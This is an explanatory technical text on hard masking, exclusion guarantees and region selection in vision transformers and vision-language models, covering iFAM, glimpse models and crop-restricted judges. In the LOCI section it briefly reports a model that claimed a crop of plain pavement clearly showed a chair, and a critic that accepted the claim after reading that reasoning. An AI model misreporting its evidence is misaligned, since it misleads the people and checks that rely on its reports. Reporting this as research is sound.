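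A hard mask on the input guarantees exclusion if the network removes patches outside the region before any mixing between patches. Information can then leak only at the region's edges, where a single patch can contain both bird and water. *Fragment-Aware Vision Transformers for Fresco-Fragment Style Classification* (2026), which classifies pieces of broken wall paintings, keeps any patch that contains even a little of the fragment, so the guarantee applies to whole patches and not to the fragment's exact outline.

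The program can crop a rectangle from the original image and encode it as a new picture. Nothing outside the rectangle can leak in, but a rectangle around a bird on water usually includes a fair amount of the water. Applying a mask after encoding (late masking) does not fix this, because the surroundings can still affect the vectors that are kept. *WOW-Seg* (2026), a system for labelling regions, uses late masking in this way. It crops an object along with its surroundings, encodes the crop and then keeps only the vectors under the object's mask.

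| Design | What can still affect the answer when the mask or crop is fixed |
|---|---|
| Soft weights on deep features | The whole image, through the mixed vectors and the small weights |
| Hard mask on deep features | Everything in the receptive fields of the kept positions, often the whole image |
| Hard mask on the input | Only the kept patches, including any background inside them |
| Crop, then a fresh encoding | Everything inside the rectangle |

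### How iFAM masks attention

The two-part bird model from the first section is called iFAM. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues first described it in June 2025 in *Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, which they later retitled *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*.

iFAM's selector is a version of PDiscoFormer. It compares each patch's vector with learned prototypes, one for each part of the object and one for the background, and assigns the patch accordingly. The training labels give only the class of each image, not its parts, and additional training objectives encourage the parts to be coherent. iFAM then rounds the soft assignments to zeros and ones, merges all the object parts into one mask and discards the background. The number of selected patches therefore varies from image to image.

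The predictor is a second vision transformer. It takes in the original image again, but with a modified form of attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√D + M) V

Mᵢⱼ = −∞ if patch i or patch j is unselected, and 0 otherwise

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the patches, and D is the length of each query. Row i of QKᵀ/√D contains patch i's scores for every patch. Adding 0 to a score leaves it unchanged. Adding −∞ makes the resulting weight exactly zero, because softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, and e to the power of −∞ is 0.

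#### Three patches, one layer

Suppose a photograph has three patches, showing the bill, the wing and some water, and the selector keeps the bill and the wing. To keep the arithmetic short, let each patch's value be a single number: 6 for the bill, 3 for the wing and 12 for the water.

The bill's query gives scores of 0.69 to the bill, 0 to the wing and 1.10 to the water. Raising e to these powers gives about 2, 1 and 3, which add up to 6. Without a mask, the weights are 2/6, 1/6 and 3/6, and the bill receives

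(2/6 × 6) + (1/6 × 3) + (3/6 × 12) = 8.5

With the mask, the water's score becomes −∞ and its 3 becomes 0. The weights are now 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the bill receives

(2/3 × 6) + (1/3 × 3) + (0 × 12) = 5

In the second photograph, forest replaces the water. The forest has a value of 0 and gets a score of 0 from the bill, so the bill receives 3.75 without the mask and still receives 5 with it. The table also includes the wing, whose query gives exponentials of 1, 1 and 2 in both photographs.

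| | Water, no mask | Forest, no mask | Water, masked | Forest, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill receives | 8.5 | 3.75 | 5 | 5 |
| Wing receives | 8.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Late masking takes the values from the two columns without a mask and then deletes the third patch. The final layer receives 8.5 and 8.25 for one photograph and 3.75 and 2.25 for the other, although the bill and the wing are the same in both.

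With iFAM's mask, the two selected patches leave the first layer with the same vectors in both photographs. Those vectors are the input to the second layer, so the patches' vectors also match after that layer and every later one. This holds only if every layer is masked. The water patch still carries information about its own pixels after the first layer, so a single unmasked layer later on would let that information reach the selected patches.

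Every score in the water patch's row is −∞. Softmax over that row would divide zero by zero, so a program has to skip the row or drop the patch. Neither choice affects the selected patches.

The class token and any registers need the same treatment. If the class token could take in information from the water in one layer, it could pass that information to the bill in the next. The fresco classifier's mask has an explicit entry that lets the class token interact with patches of the fragment but not with pure background.

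### Birds on the wrong background

Before building iFAM, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) compared early and late masking directly in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*. They trained networks to name the 200 bird species in CUB, then tested them on the Waterbirds images, which show the same birds on other backgrounds. The early and late versions used the same masks, which came from a segmentation network trained on human outlines of the birds. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the swapped backgrounds. "Frozen" means that the researchers trained only the final layer, and "fine-tuned" means that they trained the whole network.

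| Network | No mask | Late mask | Early mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base, frozen | 66.0 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Base, fine-tuned | 76.2 | 78.4 | 87.0 |
| Vision transformer, frozen | 76.6 | 76.6 | 86.9 |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 68.4 | 74.8 | 88.8 |

Late masking made no difference in the frozen transformer, but in the frozen convolutional network it helped almost as much as early masking, probably because a convolutional network's features still depend mainly on nearby pixels. Fine-tuning widened the gap in both networks. The training photographs show birds in their usual habitats, so a network that still gets information about the background can improve its training accuracy by learning to use it.

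Accuracy also depended on the depth of the mask. In the smallest ConvNeXt tested, it was 77.2% with the mask after the last stage, 81.2% with the mask one stage earlier, and 88.0% with the mask on the image itself. In the largest one, moving the mask back by one stage raised accuracy only from 79.4% to 79.7%, but masking the image raised it to 88.2%.

The patches account for only part of the 14-point gap between 74.8% and 88.8%. In both of those transformers, the final layer received the class token as well as the average of the patch vectors. When Aniraj and colleagues left out the class token, the late-masked model rose to 84.5% and the early-masked one to 89.2%, which narrowed the gap to 4.7 points. Leaving out the class token is therefore a minimum precaution when late masking is unavoidable.

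Early masking guarantees that nothing outside the region leaks in, but it doesn't always give higher accuracy. In one comparison with a frozen transformer and no class token, late masking scored 71.6% and early masking 66.4%. Early masking in this study meant painting the background black and then processing every patch as usual, and a frozen network has been trained on few such images.

### What iFAM's second stage adds

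iFAM has to find the region without human outlines. Aniraj and colleagues tested it on the bird species with swapped backgrounds, on the two-way Waterbirds task and on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs. In MetaShift's training images, cats mostly appear indoors, near sofas and beds, and dogs outdoors, near benches and bicycles. All the test images are indoors, so a network that relies on the setting tends to mistake dogs for cats. The first two columns give worst-group accuracy in per cent, and the last gives ordinary accuracy.

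| Model | Waterbirds | MetaShift | Species, swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without a mask, fine-tuned | 95.8 | 76.8 | 68.4 |
| PDiscoFormer, 4 parts | 87.4 | 75.5 | 76.0 |
| PDiscoFormer, 8 parts | 84.3 | 83.6 | 76.8 |
| iFAM, 4 parts | 96.4 | 88.6 | 86.1 |
| iFAM, 8 parts | 97.0 | 78.8 | 86.2 |

On the species task, iFAM comes within three points of the early-masked model that used human outlines. On Waterbirds, it is only slightly better than a fine-tuned DINOv2 transformer with no mask. That transformer scores far above the 60.0% that an ordinary classifier reached in 2019, so high worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is poor evidence that a model cannot use the background. The dataset is still useful for comparing early and late masking. With true outlines of the birds, late masking scored 84.0% and early masking 97.2%.

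Aniraj and colleagues removed components one at a time from the four-part version to see which mattered. Without the second stage, the model is PDiscoFormer, and worst-group accuracy on MetaShift falls from 88.6% to 75.5%. Keeping the second stage but using soft masks gives 86.3%. On the bird species, soft masks lower accuracy by only 0.4 points.

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from masking early, and rounding the mask to zeros and ones adds little. But rounding is still necessary to guarantee that the background is excluded, because nobody can tell from a soft mask whether the background decided a particular answer.

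The 13-point drop also depends on the number of parts. With eight parts, PDiscoFormer outperforms iFAM on MetaShift, scoring 83.6% against 78.8%. One of iFAM's eight parts covered indoor furnishings, which are associated with cats in the training images, and the merged mask passed them to the predictor. A user who notices such a part can switch it off.

The same problem limited iFAM on SIIM-ACR, a set of chest X-rays for detecting collapsed lungs. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube, so many of the positive scans show one, and a network can learn to detect the tube instead. On scans without a tube, iFAM scored 65.9, a fine-tuned transformer 54.3, and PDiscoFormer 46.7, on a scale where guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100. iFAM's regions still included areas with tubes, and early masking can only remove misleading evidence that lies outside the region.

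#### The cost of a second pass

iFAM processes each image twice. Aniraj and colleagues estimate the cost at about 22.8 billion operations per image, compared with 17.5 billion for one ordinary transformer, an increase of about 30%. The estimate assumes images of 224 by 224 pixels, a selected region that covers 30% of the image and a program that actually drops the other patches. If the program keeps them and only masks the attention, the second pass costs as much as the first and the total roughly doubles. The bird models also use larger images, 518 pixels wide. On one consumer graphics card, without any such savings, iFAM processed 43 of these per second, or 151 of the smaller ones.

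### Selecting tokens in a vision-language model

The encoder of a vision-language model is usually a vision transformer, and a further layer converts its patch vectors into tokens for the language model, as Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) describe in *Encoded but Unused*. A simple way to restrict such a model is to keep only the tokens at the bird's position. This is late masking, because the encoder has already mixed information from across the image before the other tokens are dropped.

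Evidence of how much this matters is mixed. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, a study from August, used causal tracing to look for the tokens that influence a model most. They began with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text. They recorded its score for a clear image and for a noisy copy, then ran the noisy copy again with one token's vector restored from the clear run. The influence of that token is the share of the lost score that comes back:

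influence = (restored score − noisy score) / (clear score − noisy score)

They then compared each token's influence with how far its patch overlapped the object named in the text. Over 100 samples, the correlation was only 0.062. It stayed below 0.1 in the larger models they tested, including LLaVA and Qwen-2.5, and several of the most influential tokens had no overlap with the object.

The measure of overlap makes some of these results hard to interpret. It divides the area shared by the patch and the object's box by the total area the two cover, so a patch entirely inside a box twenty times its size scores 0.05. The study's main example is a token with an influence of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, for the text "the lady with the blue shirt". That patch could lie entirely on the lady. The tokens with zero overlap are better evidence that influential information can lie outside the object.

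Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, found that most information about an object stays close to it. They replaced the tokens covering an object with an average token and asked the model to list everything in the image. Replacing the object's tokens lowered the rate at which LLaVA-1.5-7B named the object from 58.1% to 19.4%, while replacing the same number of random tokens lowered it only to 56.6%. For InternVL-3.5, replacing the object's tokens lowered the rate from 83.3% to 33.2%.

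Guessing from the scene does not easily explain the remaining 19.4% and 33.2%, because the researchers had chosen images in which the models failed to identify the object once software had painted it out. Painting the object out works like early masking, and replacing its tokens works like late masking. The models sometimes named the object when its tokens were replaced but not when it was painted out, so the encoder had probably moved some of the information into other tokens. Much of it was in nearby tokens, since the figures fell to 10.6% and 20.7% when the researchers also replaced the tokens up to two positions away.

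A leak of this size may not matter to someone who only wants to know where a model stores information. But it matters to someone who needs a guarantee that nothing outside the region affects the answer, because the few cases where the background decides the answer may be the ones they are worried about.

Some systems select tokens in this way for other purposes. In *When Do Frozen VLMs Respond to Image-Free Object-Token Edits?*, Son, Choi and colleagues (2026) turn each object in an aerial photograph into one token by averaging the deep features inside the object's outline. The language model receives only these tokens from the image. The researchers subtract half of the image's average feature from each token to reduce what the tokens have in common, but this cannot remove everything that one object's features contain about another.

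Son and colleagues found that, in crowded scenes, deleting an object's token barely changed the model's answer about whether the object was there. After ordinary training, deleting that token lowered the probability of "yes" by only 0.002 more than deleting an irrelevant one. They attribute this mainly to training, and training on edited examples did raise the difference by 0.047. Traces of the deleted object in the remaining tokens could also contribute, and this experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

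Early masking is possible in these models too. *Cloak* (2026) describes a robot controller, built on a vision-language model, that hides the robot's own gripper in images from its wrist camera so that it still works with a different gripper. The controller gives masked patches a score of −∞ in every attention layer of the vision encoder, then applies the same mask inside the language model. The second step is needed because the encoder still outputs a vector for each masked patch, and that vector contains information from the patch's own pixels. A second camera films the scene from outside. *Cloak* leaves its images unmasked because they had little effect on the problem, so the masking does not cover everything the model receives.

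Cropping before the encoder can also let through information from outside the region. InternVL-3.5 cuts large images into tiles and encodes each one separately, so a token from one tile contains nothing from the others. But it also encodes a small copy of the whole image, so keeping a single tile's tokens restricts the model to that tile only if the small copy's tokens are removed too.

### Checking the guarantee

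The exclusion guarantee follows from the design, but a program may not implement the design correctly. There is a direct check:

1. Run the selector on a photograph and save the mask.
2. Make a copy of the photograph in which every unselected patch contains something else, such as noise, black or a different scene.
3. Run the predictor on both versions with the saved mask, without running the selector again.
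4. Compare the full set of scores that the predictor gives to the possible answers.

The scores should be identical. Matching labels are not enough, because a leak can change the scores a good deal without changing the label. Some graphics hardware adds numbers in a varying order, which causes tiny rounding differences, so it helps to measure these first by running the same photograph twice.

Any larger difference means there is a leak. The program may have left the class token unmasked, or added −10 to the scores instead of −∞. Subtracting 10 from a score still leaves about 0.005% of its former weight relative to the others. The leak can also occur before the predictor. If the program adjusts the contrast using the average brightness of the whole photograph, the water affects every pixel of the bird. The test catches this only if the program makes the replacement in the original file, before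 any resizing or adjustment. But resizing blends pixels across patch borders, so a change right next to the region can legitimately alter pixels inside it.

A predictor that ignores its input would also pass this check, so a second test should change the pixels inside the region and confirm that the scores change. Running the check on a late-masked version of the same model is also useful, because if that version passes, the replacement was probably too mild to reveal a leak.

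## How does a model learn which region to choose?

A predictor that passes these checks uses only the patches it receives, so its answer depends heavily on how the selector learned to choose them. In most two-part models, the training images come only with labels such as "land bird", which don't show which patches are right. The selector has to use the predictor's performance to learn which patches to choose.

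### What the training objective rewards

The usual objective has two terms, and training adjusts both parts of the model to make their sum small:

loss = −ln p(correct label | x_S, S) + λ · |S|

The first term, −ln p, is the prediction loss, where p is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. It is 0 when p is 1 and grows as p falls, so it favors regions from which the predictor can identify the correct label. The second term penalizes each of the |S| selected patches by a fixed amount λ. Without it, the selector could pass the whole photograph to the predictor. Some models instead fix the number of patches, for example at ten, and need no penalty.

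This formula does not require the selected region to be one that people would call evidence. Suppose a photograph shows a waterbird over water, and the selector could select either ten patches of the bird's head or two patches of water. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Region | p | Prediction loss | Total at λ = 0.02 | Total at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten patches of head | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
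| Two patches of water | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With a penalty of 0.02 per patch, selecting the water gives the lower total loss, while at 0.01 selecting the head does. The region that a user sees as the reason for the answer can therefore depend on a penalty the developers chose. Because the two parts of the model share a loss, the choice of patches can also come to encode the label.

### Why a yes-or-no choice blocks the gradient

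Neural networks learn from gradients. For each weight, backpropagation computes how much the loss would change if the weight rose slightly, and training then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. This works for the predictor but not for a selector that uses a cutoff. Suppose the selector passes on every patch that scores above 0.5, and one patch scores 0.70. If a weight change raises that score to 0.71, the mask stays the same, the predictor receives the same pixels, and the loss doesn't change, so the gradient is zero. The loss can change only when a score crosses 0.5, where it jumps and has no gradient, so backpropagation gives no direction for adjusting the selector's weights.

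Trying every option is not practical either, since there are about 18 quadrillion ways to choose ten patches out of 196.

### One REINFORCE update by hand

REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning rule from 1992, gets around this by making the choice random. The selector gives each candidate region a probability and draws one. If the answer turns out well, training makes that region more likely. The mask has no useful slope, but the probability of drawing it does:

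change in a selector weight = step size × (R − b) × slope of ln π(drawn region)

Here π is the selector's probability for the region it drew. R is the reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is a baseline, an estimate of the typical reward.

Suppose the image of the land bird over water has two candidate regions, the bill and a patch of water, which the selector chooses with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. A single number z sets both probabilities through π(bill) = 1/(1 + e^−z), so z starts at 0.405. The slope of ln π(bill) with respect to z is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the slope of ln π(water) is −0.6. If the predictor is right when it receives the bill and wrong when it receives the water, the average reward is 0.6. We use this average as the baseline and a step size of 1.

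| Region drawn | Reward | Change in z, no baseline | New π(bill) | Change in z, baseline 0.6 | New π(bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 1 | 1 × 0.4 = 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Water | 0 | 0 × (−0.6) = 0 | 0.60 | (−0.6) × (−0.6) = 0.36 | 0.68 |

Without a baseline, drawing the water doesn't update the selector, whereas with one, drawing either region makes the bill more likely. The average update is 0.24 both without the baseline (0.6 × 0.40) and with it (0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36), which is also the true slope of the expected reward. The baseline makes the updates less noisy by bringing the two possible values closer together.

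If the photograph shows a waterbird instead of a land bird, and the predictor is right from either region, the reward is 1 whichever region the selector draws. The baseline is also 1, so the update is zero, and photographs like this one never push the selector towards the bird.

The predictor learns at the same time, by ordinary gradients, from whichever region the selector drew. *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) proves that both kinds of learning are parts of the gradient of the expected loss. In our example, the expected loss is 0.6 times the loss with the bill plus 0.4 times the loss with the water. Training can lower it by reducing the loss with either region, which is ordinary learning, or by shifting probability to the region with the lower loss, which is REINFORCE with the negative loss as its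 reward.

The main drawback is noise, because one reward for ten patches doesn't show which of them helped. Mnih and colleagues found it difficult to train a selector to choose among more than 25 separate locations, so they had theirs produce continuous coordinates instead. Harvey, Teng and Wood (2019) write in *Near-Optimal Glimpse Sequences for Improved Hard Attention Neural Network Training* that the noise makes training especially hard when a model takes many glimpses.

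### Gumbel-softmax and the straight-through trick

The Gumbel-softmax method keeps the randomness but makes the choice soft enough to have a slope. It first adds random noise to the logarithm of each region's probability. If the noise follows a particular distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, then taking the region with the largest total selects the bill exactly 60% of the time and the water 40%. The method then replaces "take the largest" with a softmax:

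weight of region i = e^((ln πᵢ + noiseᵢ)/τ) / (the same expression summed over all regions)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favor the region with the highest total. Suppose the noise is 0.2 for the bill and 1.1 for the water, which makes the totals −0.31 and 0.18. With τ at 1, the weights are 0.38 for the bill and 0.62 for the water. With τ at 0.1, they are about 0.01 and 0.99. The weights change smoothly with the selector's probabilities, so backpropagation works. But the predictor receives a blend of both regions, so there is no exclusion guarantee while the weights are soft. Lowering the temperature reduces the blending but makes the slopes erratic, with values near zero in most places and very large ones where two regions almost tie.

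The straight-through trick restores the exact mask by rounding the weights to 0 and 1 when the model computes its answer, so the predictor never receives a blend. Backpropagation skips the rounding and uses the slopes of the soft weights, which means the selector learns from the slopes of a slightly different model. Those slopes describe the effect of letting in a little more of a patch, but the real selector can only let in all of it or none. If letting in a little of a water patch would lower the loss but letting in the whole patch would raise it, the update goes the wrong way.

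Wang, Yue and colleagues compared several ways of choosing regions in AdaptiveNN, their 2025 glimpse model. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet, with a vision transformer as the main network.

| How the model chose | One region | Four regions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 73.5 | 79.4 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 73.2 | 79.7 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap, refined | 77.0 | 80.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.2 | 81.8 |

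Gumbel-softmax did little better here than choosing at random. With a convolutional network and one region, it beat random choice by 1.9 points, and reinforcement learning beat Gumbel-softmax by a further 5.6 points. These figures come from the developers of the winning method and concern where to place a square window. Switching separate patches on and off is a different problem, so the figures are weak evidence about which method suits a mask like the one in our bird example.

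### Glimpse models from digits to ImageNet

The first tests of deep glimpse models used very small images. Mnih and colleagues trained theirs on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, with glimpses of 8 by 8. A model with one random glimpse misclassified 42.85% of the digits. With six learned glimpses, the error fell to 1.29%, even though six glimpses cover at most 49% of the pixels. A simple network given the whole image had a slightly higher error of 1.35%.

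Later that year, *Multiple Object Recognition with Visual Attention* (Ba, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu, 2014) trained a glimpse model to find and name several objects in one image from class labels alone. *Attention for Fine-Grained Categorization* (Sermanet, Frome and Real, 2014) applied the same design to classifying dog breeds. The model learned to direct its glimpses at faces and fur without training on bounding boxes. But Elsayed and colleagues later pointed out that it gained little from glimpses after the first.

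Elsayed and colleagues wanted a glimpse model that worked on ImageNet. An untrained selector rarely finds a patch that leads to the right one of 1,000 categories, so nearly every reward is 0 and REINFORCE has little to learn from. Saccader's training deals with this in three steps, all of which use only class labels:

1. The classifying network trains without a selector. It makes a prediction at each of 361 positions in the image, and training improves the average of these predictions.
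2. The selector learns to list the positions in order of the classifying network's highest score for any category.
3. Both parts train together. REINFORCE gives a reward of 1 if the answer after six glimpses is right, and the baseline is the average accuracy on the current batch of images.

The second step gives the selector a much better starting point, but it ranks patches by their highest score even when that score is for the wrong category. If the correct category is "gull", a patch of water with a strong response for "lake" still ranks above a patch of feathers with a weaker response for "gull".

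The best version passed its glimpses to a second, stronger classifier at higher resolution. It was right 75.03% of the time on ImageNet, and the second classifier processed only 29.47% of the image. On a sample of 3,906 images, the basic version scored 70.1%. Its classifying network scored 72.0% when it averaged over all 361 positions, and an ordinary network scored 76.7%. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from classifying small patches separately, and choosing only six of them lowered accuracy by about two more points.

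In an occlusion test, Elsayed and colleagues blacked out the patches that Saccader had chosen and gave the rest of the image to an ordinary classifier. The classifier's accuracy fell more than when they blacked out patches chosen at random, by edge detection or by the classifying network's scores alone. The chosen patches evidently contain much of the information another network needs to classify the image. The test is weaker evidence about Saccader's own answers, because a different network did the classifying.

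#### When reward-based training fails

Learned glimpses are not always better than random ones. In *Probabilistic Hard Attention Model For Sequentially Observed Scenes*, Rangrej and Clark (2021) retrained the 2014 design on house numbers and on four sets of ordinary photographs. On the photographs, even an improved version did worse than a model that looked at random locations. Rangrej and Clark suspect that choosing a location and classifying the image compete for the same internal memory.

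One model learns to choose regions without using rewards. It predicts what the unseen regions contain, estimates how much each would change its current answer, and selects the region with the largest estimated change. It never receives the whole image, even as a shrunken copy. After a couple of glimpses, it was 2 to 10% more accurate than the models its developers compared it with.

Harvey and colleagues kept REINFORCE but also trained the selector to imitate good glimpse locations, which they computed in advance for some of the training images. On photographs of faces, the 2014 design had spread its later glimpses almost evenly over the picture. With the added training, the glimpses concentrated on the informative parts of the face, and the selector learned faster. Finding the good locations takes a lot of computation, but other networks trained on the same task can reuse them.

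### AdaptiveNN and other recent successors

AdaptiveNN first quickly scans a shrunken copy of the whole image. One small network then picks a location, and a large network processes the full-resolution square there. Another small network estimates how much a further look would help, and the model stops when that estimate falls below a threshold. AdaptiveNN matches the 81.6% ImageNet accuracy of an ordinary vision transformer with less than a fifth of the computation. For traffic signs in large road photographs, it needs about a twenty-eighth of the computation.

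Wang, Yue and colleagues also present the chosen squares as a way to interpret the model. They trained it to detect pneumonia using scans labeled only as showing the disease or not. In their example scans, the squares fell on the cloudy areas that radiologists had marked, but we can't judge from examples how often the squares miss.

The answer also depends on features from the shrunken copy, so the squares don't fully account for it. With random squares, AdaptiveNN still reaches 73.5% on ImageNet, only 4.7 points less than with learned ones. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) describes a similar problem in Foveater, an earlier model with a sharp centre and blurred surroundings. The blurred part contributed most to Foveater's accuracy, which made it hard to judge whether the model had chosen good places to look.

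*EVA* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) trained a glimpse model with REINFORCE on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. It scored how closely the model's glimpses followed people's gaze, after correcting for the tendency of both to stay near the centre. Adding a stronger image network to a plain version raised accuracy but made the glimpses less human-like. The finished model also adjusts how randomly it explores and how much each glimpse changes its running summary. It was more accurate than Saccader (79.77% compared with 77.80%) and had a higher gaze score, so the trade-off is not inevitable. A close match with human gaze would make the glimpses more plausible as an explanation, but not more faithful.

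### Boxes and text queries

A selector that learns only from answers needs no human annotation beyond the class labels, which are required anyway. It can also find evidence that nobody thought to mark. But with no record of which regions it should select, a person can check only whether its regions lead to right answers and whether they look sensible.

With box annotations, people mark the evidence in the training images and the selector learns to reproduce their boxes. Ordinary gradients are enough, because each image comes with the correct location. Object detectors have long been trained this way. Marking the images can require experts. For AdaptiveNN, 18 radiologists at 16 institutions drew the boxes on roughly 30,000 chest X-rays. The boxes also let people measure how often the selector finds the marked area on new images, and tell whether a wrong answer came from choosing a bad region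 or misreading a good one. They may add little accuracy, since iFAM learned its regions from class labels alone and still came close to the model that used human outlines of the birds.

A third option is an off-the-shelf detector that takes a text query. Its developers have already trained it on a large collection of boxes and phrases, so it can return a box for "bird" without new annotations, but it is a second large network to run. A person can read the query and see whether the box contains a bird. If the query is the same for every photograph, its wording can't reveal the label, but if another model writes it after processing the photograph, the query may already contain the answer, such as "duck". The detector also needs a name for the evidence and enough training examples of it, so it will probably find a bird but may well miss the faint edge of a collapsed lung.

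## What happens when a vision-language model must answer from the selected evidence alone?

A program can crop a photograph to the box that a detector returns and give a vision-language model only the crop. The model then can't use any other pixels, a restriction that crop-and-zoom models lack. This restriction can raise accuracy on questions about small objects, because the object fills more of the model's input, but on questions about charts the model can lose more than half of its correct answers. Several recent systems separate the search for evidence from the answer, but most of them reintroduce the full image at a later step, so we need to check what each step receives.

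### Answering from one crop

Zhang and Pan (2026), in *Q-CueGraph*, built a system whose answering step normally receives only a crop and the question. That step, the reader, is an unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the selector is a separate program. For a photograph, the selector passes words from the question to OWLv2, a detector that takes text queries, and ranks the boxes by the detector's confidence. For a document it works like this:

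1. Text-recognition software finds the lines of text on the page and records their positions.
2. The program looks for words from the question in those lines. Rare words count for more than words that appear all over the page.
3. It extends each match to the right along its row and to the row below, because forms usually print a value beside or under its label.
4. It ranks the extended regions, keeps the best one, two or four, and draws a single rectangle around them.
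5. It crops that rectangle from the original image, and the reader answers from the crop.

In symbols, the answer is

y = f(crop(I, r), q)

where I is the image, r the rectangle and q the question. Because the reader encodes the crop as a new picture, the system has an exclusion guarantee.

When the detector finds nothing, the reader gets the whole image instead of a crop, which happened for 3.7% of the questions on V*. One variant, for text in photographs, also uses the whole image when no text in the picture matches a word in the question. This happened for 74.5% of the questions in TextVQA, a benchmark about such text. A user of that variant would have to know, for each answer, whether the reader had a crop or the whole image.

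On V*, the reader scored 69.6% with the whole image and 83.2% with crops that covered 19.1% of it on average. Using the crops corrected 36 wrong answers and made 10 correct answers wrong. Zhang and Pan also had the same model choose its own crop by showing it the whole image and asking for one box. It scored 80.1% when it answered from that crop.

### Judges that work from the crops

In *LOCI*, Bousselham, Caron and colleagues (2026) instead restrict a judge, called the critic, to the selected evidence. A locator, which has the full image, writes short programs that cut out up to four crops per turn. The critic then decides whether the crops are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, it writes feedback and the locator tries again, for up to ten turns. The locator and the critic are the same model with different instructions and inputs.

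Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.8% on V* when answering directly and 89.2% with a locator but no critic. Adding a critic that could see the locator's reasoning lowered accuracy to 87.2%, while adding one that couldn't see it raised accuracy to 92.7%. In one transcript, a crop showed only pavement, but the locator wrote that it clearly showed a blue folded chair, and the critic accepted it. The two critics' results differ by only about ten questions, but accuracy was also lower, at 85.9%, when one model located, checked and answered in a single conversation with its own reasoning in view.

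The paper is less clear about what the critic could see. In the formal description of the method, the critic receives the question, the original image and the crops. Elsewhere, including in the appendix's prompt, the paper lists only the question and the crops. But in one of the appendix's transcripts, the critic directs the locator to the far right of the image, where a path leads into some trees. Unless an earlier crop was very wide, the critic needed the full image to write that. We therefore can't be sure that the critic judged the crops without seeing the full image, though the benefit of hiding the locator's reasoning doesn't depend on this.

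In any case, nothing guarantees that the final answer relies only on the crops. The locator writes it with the full image still in its context. In a version with several locators, a separate step writes the answer, and the paper gives that step the full image too, although its prompt mentions only crops. The ablations vary the number of crops, the number of turns and the underlying model, but none withholds the full image from the answering step. Even the test with crops taken from human annotations, which reached 98.2%, kept it. The 92.7% result therefore doesn't measure how often the crops alone were sufficient. Testing with a reader that sees only the crops, like the one in SCCM, would measure that.

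*SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) uses crops to decide when a system should withhold its answer. A small model, called a selector although it doesn't choose regions, scores each answer, and the system abstains if the score is too low. The selector receives the question, the full image, the reasoning, the crops and the answer. It estimates whether the answer is right, whether the crops cover the evidence, and whether the answer fits the crops.

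A model judges answers without the full image only during the preparation of training data. It sees the crops and the final message, and labels whether the answer fits the crops. People agreed with 92% of 200 sampled labels. But the final message includes some of the answering model's reasoning, and LOCI's results suggest that such text can mislead a judge.

If at most 5% of the answers given may be wrong, OpenAI's o3 can answer 23.1% of the V* questions using SIEVES scores, and none using a scorer trained only to predict correctness. The crops help identify which answers to trust, even though o3 also had the full image when it wrote them.

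*SEE* (Popa, Zhang and Dimitriadis, 2026) has a model answer from single crops, but combines those answers with answers from the full image. The model first answers from the full image. If its confidence is below 0.9, it proposes up to three regions and answers from each enlarged crop separately. It also answers from the full image again, this time with its own transcript of any text. A vote weighted by confidence then decides the final answer. For example, two crop answers of "left" with confidences of 0.6 and 0.5 would lose to two full-image answers of "right" at 0.8 and 0.7. The exclusion guarantee therefore holds for each crop's answer but not for the result of the vote.

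| System | Step with a restricted view | What that step receives | What the final answer can draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-CueGraph | Reader | One crop and the question | The same, or the full image if the selector falls back |
| LOCI | Critic | Crops and the question, possibly also the full image | Full image and crops |
| SIEVES | Labeller of training data | Crops and the final message | Full image and crops |
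| SEE | Each crop's answer | One crop and the question | Votes from the crops and the full image |

### Answering from written relations

In *Relational Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi and Nishida, 2026), a vision-language model first receives the image and the question. It writes up to five relations, each made of a subject, a predicate and an object, and gives each relation an importance score between 0 and 1. The same model then answers from the relations and the question alone.

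One of their examples asks what type of food is on top of the plate near the fork. The model wrote that a pancake is near the fork (0.95), that a pancake is on the plate (0.90) and that the pancake has butter on top (0.85). To choose each word of the answer, the model runs once per relation and combines the resulting probabilities:

p(word) ∝ p(word | relation 1, q)^w₁ × p(word | relation 2, q)^w₂ × …

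Because the probabilities are multiplied, a word must be fairly likely under every relation to be chosen. The weights w come from a softmax over the importance scores, which narrows the differences between them. Scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, for example, become weights of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, and a relation with an importance of 0 still gets more than a third of the weight of one with an importance of 1. A user who reads the scores as weights would overestimate the differences in influence.

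Each run includes only one relation, so no run can combine two. For example, if one relation puts the fork to the left of the cup and another puts the cup to the left of the plate, no run has both of the facts needed to infer that the fork is to the left of the plate. On a sample of 100 questions, giving the model all the relations at once, still without the image, raised accuracy from 53% to 59%. So some of the method's loss in accuracy may come from giving the model one relation at a time rather than from the missing image.

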